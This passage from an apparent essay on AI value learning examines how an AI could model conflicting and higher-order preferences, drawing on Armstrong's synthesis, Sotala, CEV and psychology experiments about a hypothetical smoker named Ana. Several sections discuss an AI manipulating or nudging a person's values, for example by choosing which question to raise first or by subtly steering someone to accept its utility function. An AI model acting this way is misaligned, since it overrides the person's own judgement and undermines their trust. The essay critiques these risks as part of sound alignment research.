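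Like discounting, planner-doer models fit Ana's two conversations less well. A planner can account for what she told her doctor, but a doer that values only the present can't account for what she told her friends if her considered view is that smoking is worth it in general. That judgment would have to come from the planner, which would then be divided, and adding a second planner would leave the two planners in disagreement. As in sophisticated discounting, the planner counts a craving as bad only because of its effects. The models don't represent whether Ana wants to be someone who has the craving at all.

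## The view that higher-order preferences should be built into the model

Ana may dislike being someone who craves cigarettes, whether or not she gives in to the craving. A designer could model that attitude as a separate kind of preference, with rules for how it changes the weight of her other preferences. Philosophers and economists found ways to write down such preferences in the 1970s, and Stuart Armstrong later tried to turn those methods into a procedure an AI could follow.

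### Rankings of rankings

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a notation in 1974. Jeffrey treats a preference as a relation between sentences, such as "Ana abstains" and "Ana smokes". The claim that Ana prefers one to the other is also a sentence, so it can appear on either side of another preference. If "Pref" means "ranks above", an unwilling smoker satisfies both of these lines:

smoke Pref abstain

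(abstain Pref smoke) Pref (smoke Pref abstain)

First-order and second-order preferences don't contradict each other, because the first compare actions and the second compare preferences. A modeller can also add more levels. *Stanovich on CEV* quotes the psychologist Keith Stanovich on a smoker called John, who wants to smoke but wishes he preferred not to, and who prefers that wish to his desire to smoke. Stanovich thinks such third-order judgements can help people settle conflicts between their lower-order preferences, and that most people can't go beyond about three levels.

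One objection to Jeffrey's approach is that some plausible assumptions imply that a minimally rational agent must prefer to have the first-order preferences it already has. An unwilling addict, who only wishes to be free of a craving, would then not be even minimally rational, which seems harsh.

The economist Amartya Sen arrived at a similar structure in *Rational Fools* (1977), where he objected to using a single ordering to describe a person's choices, welfare and moral judgements. If knowing that other people are being tortured makes you sick, you have what Sen calls sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to act against it, you have what he calls commitment. People who act on a commitment may choose something that leaves them worse off.

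John Harsanyi had given each person two preference orderings, one ethical and one subjective. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) points out that this doesn't determine what a person should do when the two orderings conflict. Sen's solution was to rank the orderings themselves. Someone who says "I wish I liked vegetarian foods more" prefers an ordering that puts the vegetarian dish first to one that puts the lamb first. That person may choose the vegetarian dish while still preferring the lamb.

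A complete ranking of rankings quickly becomes enormous as options are added. Three options have six possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so a realistic model has to let people compare only a few of these orders. For example, Ana might know only that she would like to be someone who ranks quitting first.

Sen also thought that observed choices alone couldn't reveal commitments, and that researchers would need other evidence, including introspection and discussion.

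### What a choice of menu reveals

Some choices reveal part of the conflict. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) describes a person who chooses a lunch menu in the morning. They prefer a vegetarian dish then, but will crave a hamburger by lunchtime. Standard theory gives people no reason to restrict their own choices, so this person's preference for a menu without the hamburger shows that the hamburger is a temptation. If they also prefer a menu with both dishes to one with only the hamburger, they expect to resist it.

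Gul and Pesendorfer give the value of a menu A as

U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max[v(y)]

where x and y range over the options in A. The function u ranks options when the person can commit to one in advance, and v measures how tempting each option is. At lunch the person picks the option with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the difference in v between the most tempting option and the chosen one, much as in Fudenberg and Levine's model.

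Suppose abstaining for an evening has u = 5 and v = 0 for Ana, and smoking has u = 1 and v = 3. Her evening is worth 5 in a place without cigarettes. Where she can smoke, u + v is 5 for abstaining and 4 for smoking, so she abstains, but resisting lowers the evening's value by 3, to 2. She would therefore give up as much as 3 points to spend the evening where there are no cigarettes. If v for smoking rises to 6, she smokes, and her evening is worth 1 + 6 − 6 = 1.

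In this model Ana's preferences don't change between the afternoon and the evening, so she is clearly better off when the temptation is absent. In models where preferences change, removing an option can help one self while harming another.

The formula rests on four axioms, three of which extend the usual axioms of expected utility theory to menus. The fourth, Set Betweenness, requires that the combination of two menus is no better than the better one and no worse than the worse one. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* that this rules out plausible forms of temptation. Ana might cope with an evening of cigarettes or an evening of wine, but find an evening with both worse than either. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptations can add up in this way, but exclude such cases to stay close to the standard theory.

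A preference about menus is still not a preference about preferences. At the research station with no tobacco, Ana's menu has one item, so the two v terms cancel and only u remains. Under the formula, she has no reason to pay for the pill that would remove her craving, however strong it is.

Ji (2024), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, models people who care only about what their choice expresses, and not about its outcome. The value of choosing x from menu A is

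V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A))

In this formula, v scores each option by where the person thinks they ought to rank it, and r(A) is a reference option from the menu. Suppose abstaining scores 1 on Ana's ideal ranking and smoking scores 0. If her reference is the best option, abstaining is worth 0 and smoking −1, so she can feel guilt but never pride. If it is the worst option, they are worth 1 and 0, so she can feel pride but never guilt. An AI that kept cigarettes out of the house would spare her guilt in the first case and deprive her of pride in the second.

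But Ji defines preferring to have a preference as preferring to behave as if one had it, and sets aside wishes about one's inner state. When there is only one option, V is always 0, so this model gives no reason to buy the pill either.

### Armstrong's weights and endorsements

In 2018 Armstrong published a procedure that deals with endorsement directly, in the LessWrong post *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*. It starts from statements that a person might accept, such as "I like eating bacon" and "I want to keep slim". The AI gives each statement v a weight w(v) from 0 to 100, according to how strongly the person accepts it. The AI also estimates how far each statement approves or disapproves of various rewards, on a scale from −1 to 1. A reward here is a score for one aspect of life, such as how much the person indulges in bacon. If θ(v, R) is the endorsement that statement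 v gives to reward R, then

total weight of R = max(0, Σᵥ w(v) × θ(v, R))

The AI multiplies each reward by its total weight, adds up the results and acts to make the sum as large as possible.

The floor at zero allows the AI to distinguish three attitudes. "I want to be thin" endorses slimness, "I want to be fat" endorses its opposite, and "I don't want to care about my weight" gives both a negative endorsement. The third attitude should reduce the influence of slimness but never make the AI try to make the person fat. The floor prevents this because disapproval can at most remove a reward from the sum.

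Statements can also endorse or reject other statements, which is how higher-order preferences enter. One of Armstrong's examples is "Short-term values are less important", which counts against liking bacon. To see the effect, give bacon a weight of 60 and slimness 50. If the person must either always indulge or never indulge, bacon wins. Now let the statement about short-term values have a weight of 50 and endorse the bacon statement at −0.6. The adjusted weight of bacon is

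max(0, 60 + 50 × (−0.6)) = 30

and slimness wins.

This calculation applies the higher-order statement before using the weight of bacon. The right order is less obvious when statements refer to each other. Armstrong therefore puts all the statements in some order and works through them once. The first keeps its original weight W. Each later statement v gets

W′(v) = max(0, W(v) + Σᵤ θ(u, v) × W′(u))

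where u runs over the statements that came before it. The AI repeats this for every possible order and averages the results. No statement may endorse itself.

In half of the orders, the statement about short-term values comes before bacon and lowers bacon's value to 30, while in the other half bacon comes first and stays at 60. The average is 45, so slimness, at 50, still narrowly outranks bacon. Averaging has halved the influence of the higher-order statement, even though nothing in this example refers back to that statement, so there was no loop to resolve.

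A commenter on the post suggested adjusting all the weights together, level by level, but Armstrong's averaging handles a real loop better. Suppose "I should stick to my plans" and "I should follow my mood" each have a weight of 50 and completely reject each other. Under Armstrong's method, whichever comes first keeps its 50 and reduces the other to 0, so each averages 25 across the two orders. The commenter's method would make both weights alternate between 0 and 50 forever, a kind of failure the commenter foresaw. If the two statements fully endorsed each other, that method would raise their weights from 50 to 100 to 150 and so on, while Armstrong's would stop at an average of 75.

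Armstrong offers little justification for the rule and tells readers who want to skip the mathematics that "there is no real insight here". Sotala commented that it was hard to judge such specific choices without knowing the reasons for them. Armstrong replied that not all of them had deep philosophical justifications, and that the person's own higher-order values were meant to provide the justification. In the post, people's values can therefore favour one method of resolution over another, although the AI starts by weighing those values with the default method.

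### Weights from imagined futures

People have no view on many questions until someone raises them. Armstrong's example is liposuction. A person who first hears about it as a way for lazy people to cheat may come to oppose it, while one who hears that it helps efficient people optimise may accept it. So besides present weights, the AI also considers possible futures in which the person has thought about the question, and averages the weight they would give it over time, with later days counting slightly less. It counts only futures in which it hasn't steered the person's values. Armstrong calls the exact definition of these futures vitally important but leaves it open.

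Averaging over futures helps remove mistakes. Someone who wants to be slim only because they expect it to make them happier may find that it doesn't, and the AI should then give weight to happiness, not slimness. But Armstrong also considers a person who is committed to slimming. The AI expects them to give up as it becomes unpleasant and then make peace with their weaknesses, so it would give their present resolution little weight.

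That could go badly for Ana. Suppose her wish to quit has a weight of 50, and the AI predicts that it will stay at 50 for 60 days and then fall to 10. With Armstrong's suggested discount of 0.1 percent a day, the average weight is about 12. The AI would then give her very little help with quitting, which might make its prediction come true.

### Preferences in the mind

The 2018 procedure starts from weights and endorsements. In 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda that also addresses what a preference is and where an AI should look for one. Its basic unit is the partial preference, a comparison inside a person's mental model between situations that differ in one respect. Examples are "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)" and not wanting to go down an alley for fear of being mugged.

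Armstrong looks for preferences in people's mental models because he and Sören Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone can't establish what a person prefers. Treating the comparisons people make in these models as their preferences is a normative assumption, and Armstrong describes it as one in the agenda.

People have only a few such comparisons in mind at any moment, so the AI also has to work out how the person would answer hypothetical questions. Armstrong restricts these to "one-step" questions, which depart only slightly from the person's present experience, because a long description could create the preference the question was supposed to measure. For Ana, "Would you take a pill that ended the craving?" would be a one-step question, but not if it followed an hour's lecture on lung disease.

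In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong expects the answers to contradict each other more than answers to ordinary questions do, but he considers the pattern of contradictions itself informative. Even a single partial preference may be circular. *toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* gives the example of someone who thinks that Australia's cities get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast, which makes each city nicer than itself once you have gone all the way around.

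The agenda gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, because familiar concepts may not apply there. In a Future of Life Institute podcast, Armstrong said this was an objection only to a future where "our moral categories start breaking down", not to a hugely transformed future in general. A large loss seemed more likely to Armstrong than a large gain if those categories broke down.

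### From many preferences to one function

Armstrong's agenda separates preferences about the world from identity preferences, which concern what kind of person someone is. Wanting to understand black holes yourself is an identity preference, while wanting somebody to understand them is a preference about the world. Armstrong thinks identity preferences are more fragile, so a large gain in one may not make up for losing another. He therefore suggests combining them with a "smooth minimum", a formula whose result stays close to the lowest score.

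For example, Ana might want to be both an independent person and a loyal friend. Suppose one life scores 10 for independence and 2 for loyalty, and another scores 6 and 5. Adding the scores puts the first life ahead, 12 to 11, but taking only each life's lower score, as a smooth minimum approximately does, puts the second ahead, 5 to 2.

The whole synthesis goes roughly as follows:

1. The AI collects partial preferences and their weights, and sorts them by type.
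2. It uses any preferences about the synthesis itself, such as a wish for simple values to count for more, to adjust the method.
3. It groups similar partial preferences and uses machine learning to extend each group to situations the person never considered.
4. It combines the higher-order preferences, then raises or lowers the weights of the preferences they judge.
5. It puts the results on a common scale and combines them into one utility function.
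6. Designers, or the AI itself, check the function for disasters that the earlier steps might have missed.

The AI applies higher-order preferences first, but they don't always override other preferences. For example, a vague wish to meet some formal standard of behaviour need not outweigh a strong love for a particular person. The AI also corrects for false beliefs. If someone wants to date a person only because they wrongly think it would make them happy and respected, the function should include happiness and respect but not the relationship.

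Armstrong accepts that human preferences are very far from being a utility function, but he wants one for practical reasons. A utility function is easier to apply in new situations and more likely to stay the same if the person or the AI can self-modify. Inconsistent preferences might drift until they become consistent, and Armstrong would rather choose an acceptable end point now than leave it to chance. Because his agenda constructs this end point, it can partly accommodate Charlie Steiner's criticism that people have no "actual preferences" apart from some chosen model of them.

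The function describes the person at one time, which helps with the risk Soares raises that an AI might change its operators' preferences. If the AI serves the preferences Ana has today, it gains nothing by making her love cigarettes next month. But it also has no reason to follow her if she changes her mind for good reasons. Armstrong recognises that many people see moral growth as part of who they are, but leaves the problem largely unsolved.

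### Preferences about the answer

Some preferences refer to themselves, like "all simple preferences about my values should count for less", which is itself simple. The 2019 agenda avoids most problems with self-reference by sorting higher-order preferences into levels and letting each preference refer only to preferences at lower levels. This excludes any preference that doesn't fit into a level, and Armstrong lists self-reference among the agenda's unsolved problems.

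Preferences about the final result are harder to exclude because people have them. Armstrong describes people who strongly prefer that a moral theory guide all of their values, and who would consider it a serious failure if the theory guided only 99.99 percent of them. Weighted addition can satisfy this preference only if everything else has a weight of zero.

Another person might want their future values to agree with the AI's goal. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* gives the example of a value whose future weight is equally likely to be 0 or 10. The AI uses the average of 5, although the person would otherwise never give the value that weight. The person's wish for agreement then gives the AI a motive to manipulate them until their weight is 5.

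The most common difficulty of this kind may be that people dislike being told what they want. If an AI announced Ana's true preferences, she might reject them for that reason alone. Armstrong replied in 2018 that an objection that applies equally to every proposal can't help the AI choose between them, so the AI may as well ignore it. If Ana would object less to some proposals than to others, the AI can count her annoyance as one more disadvantage.

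This reply is sound if Ana is merely being contrary. But she may hold a considered view that no machine should decide what she values. Armstrong requires a strong higher-order value to strongly influence the result, unless the person's other values point strongly the other way. Changing a few weights wouldn't respect her view, since she objects to the AI assigning them.

The 2019 agenda suggests involving the person in the construction, which would partly answer the objection. It also raises the possibility of an AI with a fairly safe function subtly manipulating the person into accepting that function. A commenter replied that people who discovered this would trust the AI less and might rebel more. Such manipulation would also settle the person's conflict for them, which modelling higher-order preferences was meant to prevent.

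### How much the arbitrary choices matter

Armstrong admits to making many arbitrary choices but argues that the result only needs to be adequate. An adequate function doesn't lead to disaster by the person's current values, and it is strongly influenced by their strong values. Searching for an elegant answer seems more dangerous to Armstrong, because elegant theories tend to leave out things people care about.

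Armstrong gives the example of an AI that ends all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful. Most people would hate this, and an AI that modelled them well would predict that, so even a rough synthesis of their preferences should avoid it. The argument is plausible for outcomes that nearly everyone would reject, provided that the AI acts on the preferences it has modelled. It is less helpful for decisions on which a person is closely divided.

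Ana's shopping is one of those. Suppose that, before any adjustment, smoking has a weight of 50 and health 42. Ana doesn't want cravings to run her life, a preference with a weight of 40 that endorses smoking at −0.5. She also doesn't want to live in fear of illness, with a weight of 20 and an endorsement of −0.5 for health. Each of the two methods gives its own answer:

| Method | Smoking | Health | AI's decision |
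|---|---|---|---|
| No higher-order preferences | 50 | 42 | buy cigarettes |
| Average over all orders (2018) | 40 | 37 | buy cigarettes |
| Higher-order preferences first (2019) | 30 | 32 | don't buy |

Ana is the same in the last two rows. The purchase depends on a technical choice Armstrong made to handle loops, even though her preferences contain none.

Armstrong's best defence is that preferences are rarely completely opposed, so there is usually a compromise. If the AI could order a single cigarette for each evening out, and this satisfied both of Ana's values by 70 percent, the compromise would score 53.9 under the 2018 method and 43.4 under the 2019 method, beating both other options each time. The arbitrary choices therefore matter most when the AI can't find a good compromise, as when Ana decides that she must either stop smoking completely or not at all.

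### The agenda after 2019

Armstrong presented the agenda as a draft. He gave it at least a 10 percent chance of leading to a safe AI, and a 95 percent chance of containing ideas that would be very useful to other approaches. He wanted to make the ideas rigorous, turn them into code and test them.

Several small models followed. *Full toy model for preference learning*, from October 2019, works through the synthesis for a robot that moves two kinds of object, called rubes and bleggs, around a room with a conveyor belt. The preferences are simple, for instance that moving an object one step to the right on the belt is bad. In January 2020 Armstrong illustrated the method with preferences about Star Wars. These examples show that the steps can fit together when someone supplies the preferences and their weights, but not that an AI could find thousands of partial preferences in a real person,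 which Armstrong considered the harder part.

Like the agenda, the 2026 paper Constructive Alignment keeps levels of preference separate, without trying to reduce them to one function.

### Two ways to read Ana's wish

None of the AI's evidence about Ana is labelled as a higher-order preference. If Ana says "I don't want to want cigarettes", Armstrong's framework can represent this as a negative endorsement, which reduces the weight of her desire to smoke, or as an identity preference, which is a goal of becoming someone without the craving.

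At the research station, a negative endorsement lowers the weight the AI gives the craving, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to buy the pill. An identity preference does, because Armstrong's utility function covers a person's inner states as well as the world around them. The framework can therefore represent an objection to the desire itself, which the menu models can't. But the AI has to find out which of the two Ana means, and if it records her remark as both without checking, it may count one wish twice.

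It also has to decide when to ask. The agenda synthesises preferences at or around a single time, and Armstrong notes that a short period captures passing urges while a long one allows time for drift and manipulation. A short period is a particular problem for Ana, who might give a large weight to not being ruled by cravings when she is in the surgery, and to not living in fear when she is in the bar. Each preference would lower the weight of a different value, so the AI could build two functions on the same day that both followed her higher-order preferences, but only one would lead it to order cigarettes.

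## The view that the AI should predict how a person would settle the conflict

In Armstrong's synthesis, the decision about Ana's cigarettes depended on a formula Armstrong chose. An AI could instead predict how Ana herself would settle the conflict, and act on that prediction. Its model of her would then have to include how she thinks when two of her values conflict. Sotala's sixth requirement is for a model like this, and the 2016 paper that revised the requirements also sketches one.

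### Feelings attached to concepts

Sotala starts from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. A reward arrives at a particular moment, while the value of a situation is the total future reward the agent can expect from it. Walking to a restaurant may give Ana no pleasure, but it has value because it leads to a good meal.

An agent can't learn the value of every situation separately, so it has to group similar ones. Sotala suggests that people do this with concepts. On this account, a person's values are concepts covering situations that have brought rewards before. These concepts pick up a positive or negative feeling, called affect, and people come to value what the concepts stand for in its own right. The feeling can also spread. Someone who is afraid of snakes may start turning down trips to the zoo, and later dread any occasion when a friend might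 suggest one.

Sotala cites as evidence a DeepMind AI system that learned to play 49 Atari games. In Space Invaders, it formed similar internal representations of game states with similar values, even when the states looked different on the screen. This shows that a learning system can organise what it knows by value, but it is weak evidence that people do.

A value learner could use the model in four steps:

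1. Find out what the person experiences as rewarding or unpleasant, including food, pain, emotions and moral intuitions.
2. Map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them.
3. Use the map to rank outcomes. If the AI is unsure about an outcome, it estimates how much reward the person would get from living with it, and so how they would come to feel about it.
4. Where the rankings contradict each other, simulate the person's moral reasoning to predict which side would win.

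Ana may associate the concept of a cigarette with good feelings from evenings with friends, and the concept of being a smoker with bad feelings from her doctor's warnings. The AI would rank smoking above abstaining when it considered her friends, and below abstaining when it considered her lungs.

It is risky for the AI to rely only on how it thinks Ana would feel about a life once she was living it, because she might grow to enjoy being a contented smoker. Sotala therefore wants the AI to judge its actions by her existing values as well, so that it must not rewrite her brain if doing so would go against those values.

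### Thinking until one side feels right

Sotala bases the simulated reasoning on an account that Haidt published in 2001. Haidt argues that moral judgements usually come from intuitions, sudden feelings of approval or disapproval, and that people find their reasons afterwards. In one of his examples, people read about an adult brother and sister who secretly sleep together once. Most say it was wrong and mention the risk of birth defects, even though the siblings used two forms of contraception.

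Sotala relies on a different part of Haidt's account, about people whose intuitions conflict. Haidt's example is abortion, which may feel wrong to someone thinking about the fetus and right when they think about the woman. If the two intuitions are equally strong, the person is stuck. They may then go back and forth, attending to each party in turn and building a case for each judgement, "until one side feels right", in Haidt's words. This happens if one case turns out better, and the person then stops deliberating and loses interest in other points of view.

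To simulate this, an AI would have to know which points of view Ana would consider, what each would make her feel, how good a case she could build, and how soon she would stop. When she stops matters a great deal, because if she thought about her friends first and quickly found a good argument for smoking, she might never consider her lungs.

Sotala points out that the AI could consider far more intuitions at once than a person can, and could help people grow morally by suggesting scenarios they would have missed. That may well lead to better judgements. But the AI would no longer be predicting how Ana would settle the matter by herself, so the designer has to decide whether the AI should predict her judgement or help her improve it.

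Haidt's account also explains how people reach a judgement, but not whether they act on it. Sotala can represent an addict's wish to quit as a bad feeling attached to the concept of being a drug user. At the research station, a similar feeling about being someone who craves cigarettes would give Ana a reason to take the pill. However, Sotala admits that the model does not fully explain internal conflicts, or why people act against their higher-order desires, and suggests adding separate mental modules for short-term and long-term reward, similar to the competing systems in the economists' models. Sotala also concedes that the framework is too vague to make new predictions and leaves out less emotional kinds of moral reasoning.

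### How people settle a choice

Some experiments have measured what happens to people's preferences while they make up their minds. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked 80 students to imagine looking for a job in marketing. The students rated features that a job might have, such as a private office or a long commute, from −5 to +5. They also rated how much the office, commute, salary and holidays mattered. After an unrelated task, they chose between two offers:

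| | Splendor | Bonnie's Best |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $39,400 | $40,800 |
| Holidays | minimal | generous |
| Commute | 18 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Workspace | private office | cubicle |

The researchers also told half the students that Splendor was in a fun part of town and Bonnie's Best in a dull one, and told the other half the reverse. Location largely decided the choice. When Splendor was said to be in the fun part of town, 92 percent of the students chose it, and when Bonnie's Best was, 72 percent chose that.

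The students then rated the original features again, and their ratings had moved to fit their choice. Those who took the job at Splendor now thought better of private offices and short commutes, and less of extra money and holidays. The researchers call this a coherence shift. A lively neighbourhood has no bearing on whether a cubicle is unpleasant, so the students had no logical reason to change those ratings. They were also very confident, at above 4 on a five-point scale, even though the offers were closely matched except for location.

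One explanation is that people adjust their preferences after they commit to a choice, to feel better about it. The second experiment tested this with another 80 students and left out the information about location. The students read that one of the companies might soon disappear in a takeover, so they should put off their decision. They rated the features while they waited and again after choosing.

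Simon and colleagues combined each student's ratings into a score between −1 and 1, with lower scores favouring Bonnie's Best. Among students who eventually chose that company, the average went from −0.11 at the start to −0.23 while they were waiting and −0.27 after the decision, so most of the shift came before they decided. Among those who chose Splendor, the average went from 0.07 to 0.08 and then 0.11, and the change during the wait was too small to count as evidence. Only one of the two groups therefore supports the finding that preferences shift before commitment, although the researchers cite other studies that agree. *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations* reports a similar pattern for snacks. People's ratings of pleasure and nutrition moved in favour of the snack they chose, and did so more when the choice was hard.

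If people change the weight of their reasons as they decide, a formula with fixed weights leaves out part of how they resolve a conflict. This supports modelling the process itself. But *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, a follow-up by Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), found that students, on average, chose the job their original ratings already favoured. The shifts amplified their preferences without reversing them, so a simple sum of the original ratings might have predicted many of the choices.

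The shifts were also short-lived. Among 28 students, they had disappeared a week later. In a larger experiment with 82 students and two pairs of job offers, they faded within about 15 minutes in three of the four groups of choosers. If an AI asked Ana how much her health mattered just after she had decided to quit, her answer would probably be inflated. The researchers caution that shifts may last longer when the choice is unfamiliar or the person keeps returning to it, as smokers who want to quit constantly do.

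Barak-Corren, Bazerman and colleagues (2017) studied moral conflicts in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, using two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway train is about to kill several people. When people consider the cases separately, most would divert the train onto a track where it kills one person, but would not drop someone in front of it to stop it. The usual explanation is that people object more to using a death as a means than to causing one as a side effect.

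When participants had to consider both cases together, they tended to abandon that distinction. Some moved towards acting in both cases, because it saves more lives, and others towards acting in neither, because it is wrong to cause harm. If two people with the same pair of intuitions can resolve them in opposite ways, the AI can't predict how someone will resolve them from the intuitions alone, and also needs to know something about how that particular person thinks.

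### Reflection under better conditions

People often settle conflicts badly because they are tired, misinformed or in a hurry. Many proposals therefore rely on what a person would conclude after reflecting under better conditions. The best-known version in philosophy is reflective equilibrium, a term from John Rawls. A person compares their judgements about particular cases with their general principles, and revises whichever seems less secure until the two fit. Ana might begin with the principle that she should never risk her health for pleasure and the judgement that her skiing holidays are fine. She could give up skiing or relax the principle, which would then give her less guidance about smoking.

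In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) made the more ambitious proposal that a superintelligent AI should work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. He meant the AI to act on wishes that humanity as a whole would share, but the proposal begins with an account of what one person wants.

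In the simplest case, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. Few people would object to giving him box B.

The harder case depends on the kind of person Fred wants to be. He decides to kill a man called Steve and says it is to protect others. His real motive is hatred, though he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. The AI predicts that without the hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so it does not count the plan as part of his volition. In Armstrong's synthesis, higher-order preferences raise or lower the weights of other preferences. Yudkowsky's AI first uses them to decide whether a desire should count at all, then works out what Fred wants overall.

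Yudkowsky also names three ways in which such a prediction can be unreliable:

- **Spread** is unpredictability. Ana's reflection might end with quitting in some simulations and smoking in others.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Ana might complain if the AI bought cigarettes and also if it didn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

As these increase, the AI should become more reluctant to act on the prediction, and it should lose confidence in "do this" faster than in "don't do that". If Fred's distant future self loved cheesecake for reasons Fred can't follow now, that wouldn't justify filling his life with cheesecake, though it might be a reason not to destroy any. When spread and muddle are too great, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down safely.

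These precautions make the proposal more cautious than its name suggests, but they leave open how to carry out the extrapolation, which Yudkowsky calls "something complicated". In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, published eight years later, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) of the same institute recommended theories of this kind as a promising basis for machine ethics. They also warned, as Soares later did, that an AI told to satisfy incoherent preferences might rewrite them instead.

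### The order of reflection

The main objection to predicting a resolution is that there may be several, depending on the order in which the person considers the issues. In Sotala's account, when one side of a dilemma wins, the intuitions on the losing side may weaken, and they then carry less weight in any later dilemma where they also matter.

Suppose Ana has to decide whether to keep smoking with her friends and whether to take a regular evening shift that would leave less time for them. She gives health a strength of 4, company 5 and money 6. In each dilemma the stronger value wins, and the weaker one then loses half its strength.

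If she thinks about smoking first, company outweighs health by 5 to 4, so she decides to smoke, and health falls to 2. She then considers whether to take the shift. Money outweighs company by 6 to 5, so she takes the shift, and company falls to 2.5.

If she thinks about the shift first, money again outweighs company, which falls to 2.5. When she then thinks about smoking, health now outweighs company by 4 to 2.5. She decides to quit, and company falls to 1.25.

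| Considered first | Smoking | Evening shift | Health | Company | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | continue | accept | 2 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Evening shift | quit | accept | 4 | 1.25 | 6 |

Ana starts with the same values both times and ends up with different ones. Checking her conclusions doesn't help, because each set of final values supports the decisions that produced it. If she reconsiders smoking, she will still value company over health after the first sequence, and the reverse after the second. Either way, she could reasonably feel that she had thought the matter through.

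The example depends on how much the losing value weakens and for how long. Company has to fall by more than a fifth, from 5 to below 4, for the order to matter, and it has to stay low until Ana considers smoking. If it recovered within 15 minutes, as most of the students' ratings did, the order would matter only for dilemmas she took in quick succession. But in earlier work on legal cases, Simon and colleagues found that a shift in one decision could carry over to a later one about similar issues.

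Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, provide more direct evidence. They found that the order of hypothetical cases affected professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. For example, people were more likely to judge two trolley cases alike if they had seen the more disturbing one first. The order also affected whether the philosophers went on to endorse some, but not all, of the general principles tested.

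*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) found that asking people to think more carefully did not reduce order effects. The study tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. It asked half of them to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. The effects were no smaller among people who said they were experts on these problems or already had stable opinions. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Daily Nous, 2021) reports that later studies have confirmed that philosophers are vulnerable to such effects. But 15 seconds is a short time to reflect, and nobody has shown that the effects would survive the months or years of thought that Yudkowsky had in mind.

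An AI could avoid choosing an order by considering every dilemma at once. With her original strengths, Ana would then smoke and take the shift. But Barak-Corren and colleagues found that presenting two cases together can change the principle people use, so this method can also influence the result.

The AI would do better to run the simulation in many orders and compare the results. In the example, Ana accepts the shift in both orders, so the AI can be fairly confident about that. The two orders give different results about smoking, which Yudkowsky calls spread. This shows that her present values don't determine the answer about smoking, and the AI should not act as if they do.

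### Seven approved steps

Order is not the only way in which reflection can go astray. Armstrong, in the post *Mahatma Armstrong CEVed to death*, imagines a series of future selves, each of whom makes a change that seems good at the time:

1. Armstrong wants to value other people more.
2. The more altruistic Armstrong becomes perfectly altruistic towards humans, and cares more about animals.
3. The next sees no reason to favour humans and cares equally about every sentient creature.
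4. Sentience seems hard to define, so the next extends this concern to all living things.
5. The line between living and non-living is also unclear, so the next values everything worthwhile, including art.
6. Anything might be beautiful to someone, so the next values everything.
7. The last is distressed that animals eat each other and damage valuable rocks. He decides to destroy all life and preserve the objects that remain.

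Armstrong thinks this is possible but not inevitable, and he wants his present values to prevail if they conflict badly with the extrapolated ones. He isn't persuaded by the fact that the final values grew out of his own, since torture could also make him accept any values. When an imaginary critic objects that this is the path he would want to follow, Armstrong replies that, knowing where it leads, he would now want to change it.

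Commenters on the post replied that some of the steps are bad reasoning. For instance, deciding to value "all worthwhile things" is circular, and a wiser Armstrong should notice that. One compared the argument to that of an eighteenth-century man who refuses to give black people rights because women might be next. He would reject the conclusion based on his present values, but we don't think he should have a veto.

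If Ana's present self can reject whatever she dislikes, the AI can never tell her that she is wrong about anything important, but if she can't, a series of small changes could turn her into someone she would find repugnant. One commenter suggested, as a compromise, that the AI extrapolate only two or three steps. Another suggested letting the first and last selves argue, and accepting the result only if the last self convinces the first. That would require a way to distinguish fair argument from manipulation, and the last self might be very persuasive.

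Reflective equilibrium may carry less risk than extrapolation. According to a commenter on the post, extrapolation changes lower-level desires to match higher-order ones, whereas reflective equilibrium can revise both, so the person should have to change less overall. If Armstrong's wish to be more altruistic led him towards killing everyone, he could give up the wish. However, a person can reach more than one equilibrium, as Ana did.

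### Using the freedom to nudge

Sotala sees the lack of a single answer partly as an opportunity. If a person's reflection could lead to several sets of values, the AI might nudge them towards the set that is easiest to satisfy, but only if their existing values approved of such nudging. Some people might prefer to develop in another direction, and others to resolve their conflicts without help from an AI.

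In the example, the AI could decide whether Ana smoked by choosing which question to raise first. It would not have to lie to her, and she would agree with every step. If a weekly order of cigarettes were easier to arrange than support for quitting, the AI would have a reason to mention smoking first. The values that are easiest to satisfy are not necessarily good for her to have, and an AI that shapes her values this way comes close to the rewriting that Muehlhauser and Helm warned about.

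Asking for her consent helps, but her view of nudging may be as unsettled as her view of smoking. She might welcome a nudge after seeing her doctor and resent it after an evening with friends. Her answer could then depend on when the AI asks, so the AI would also need her consent to its choice of timing. Such cases are a reason to limit how far an AI may influence a person's preferences, whatever it predicts they would want on reflection.

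### Asking people to reflect

Simulating a person's reflection in detail is still mostly a proposal. Some recent systems instead prompt people to reflect and then learn from what they conclude. Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built one that uses conversation with a language model, described in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*.

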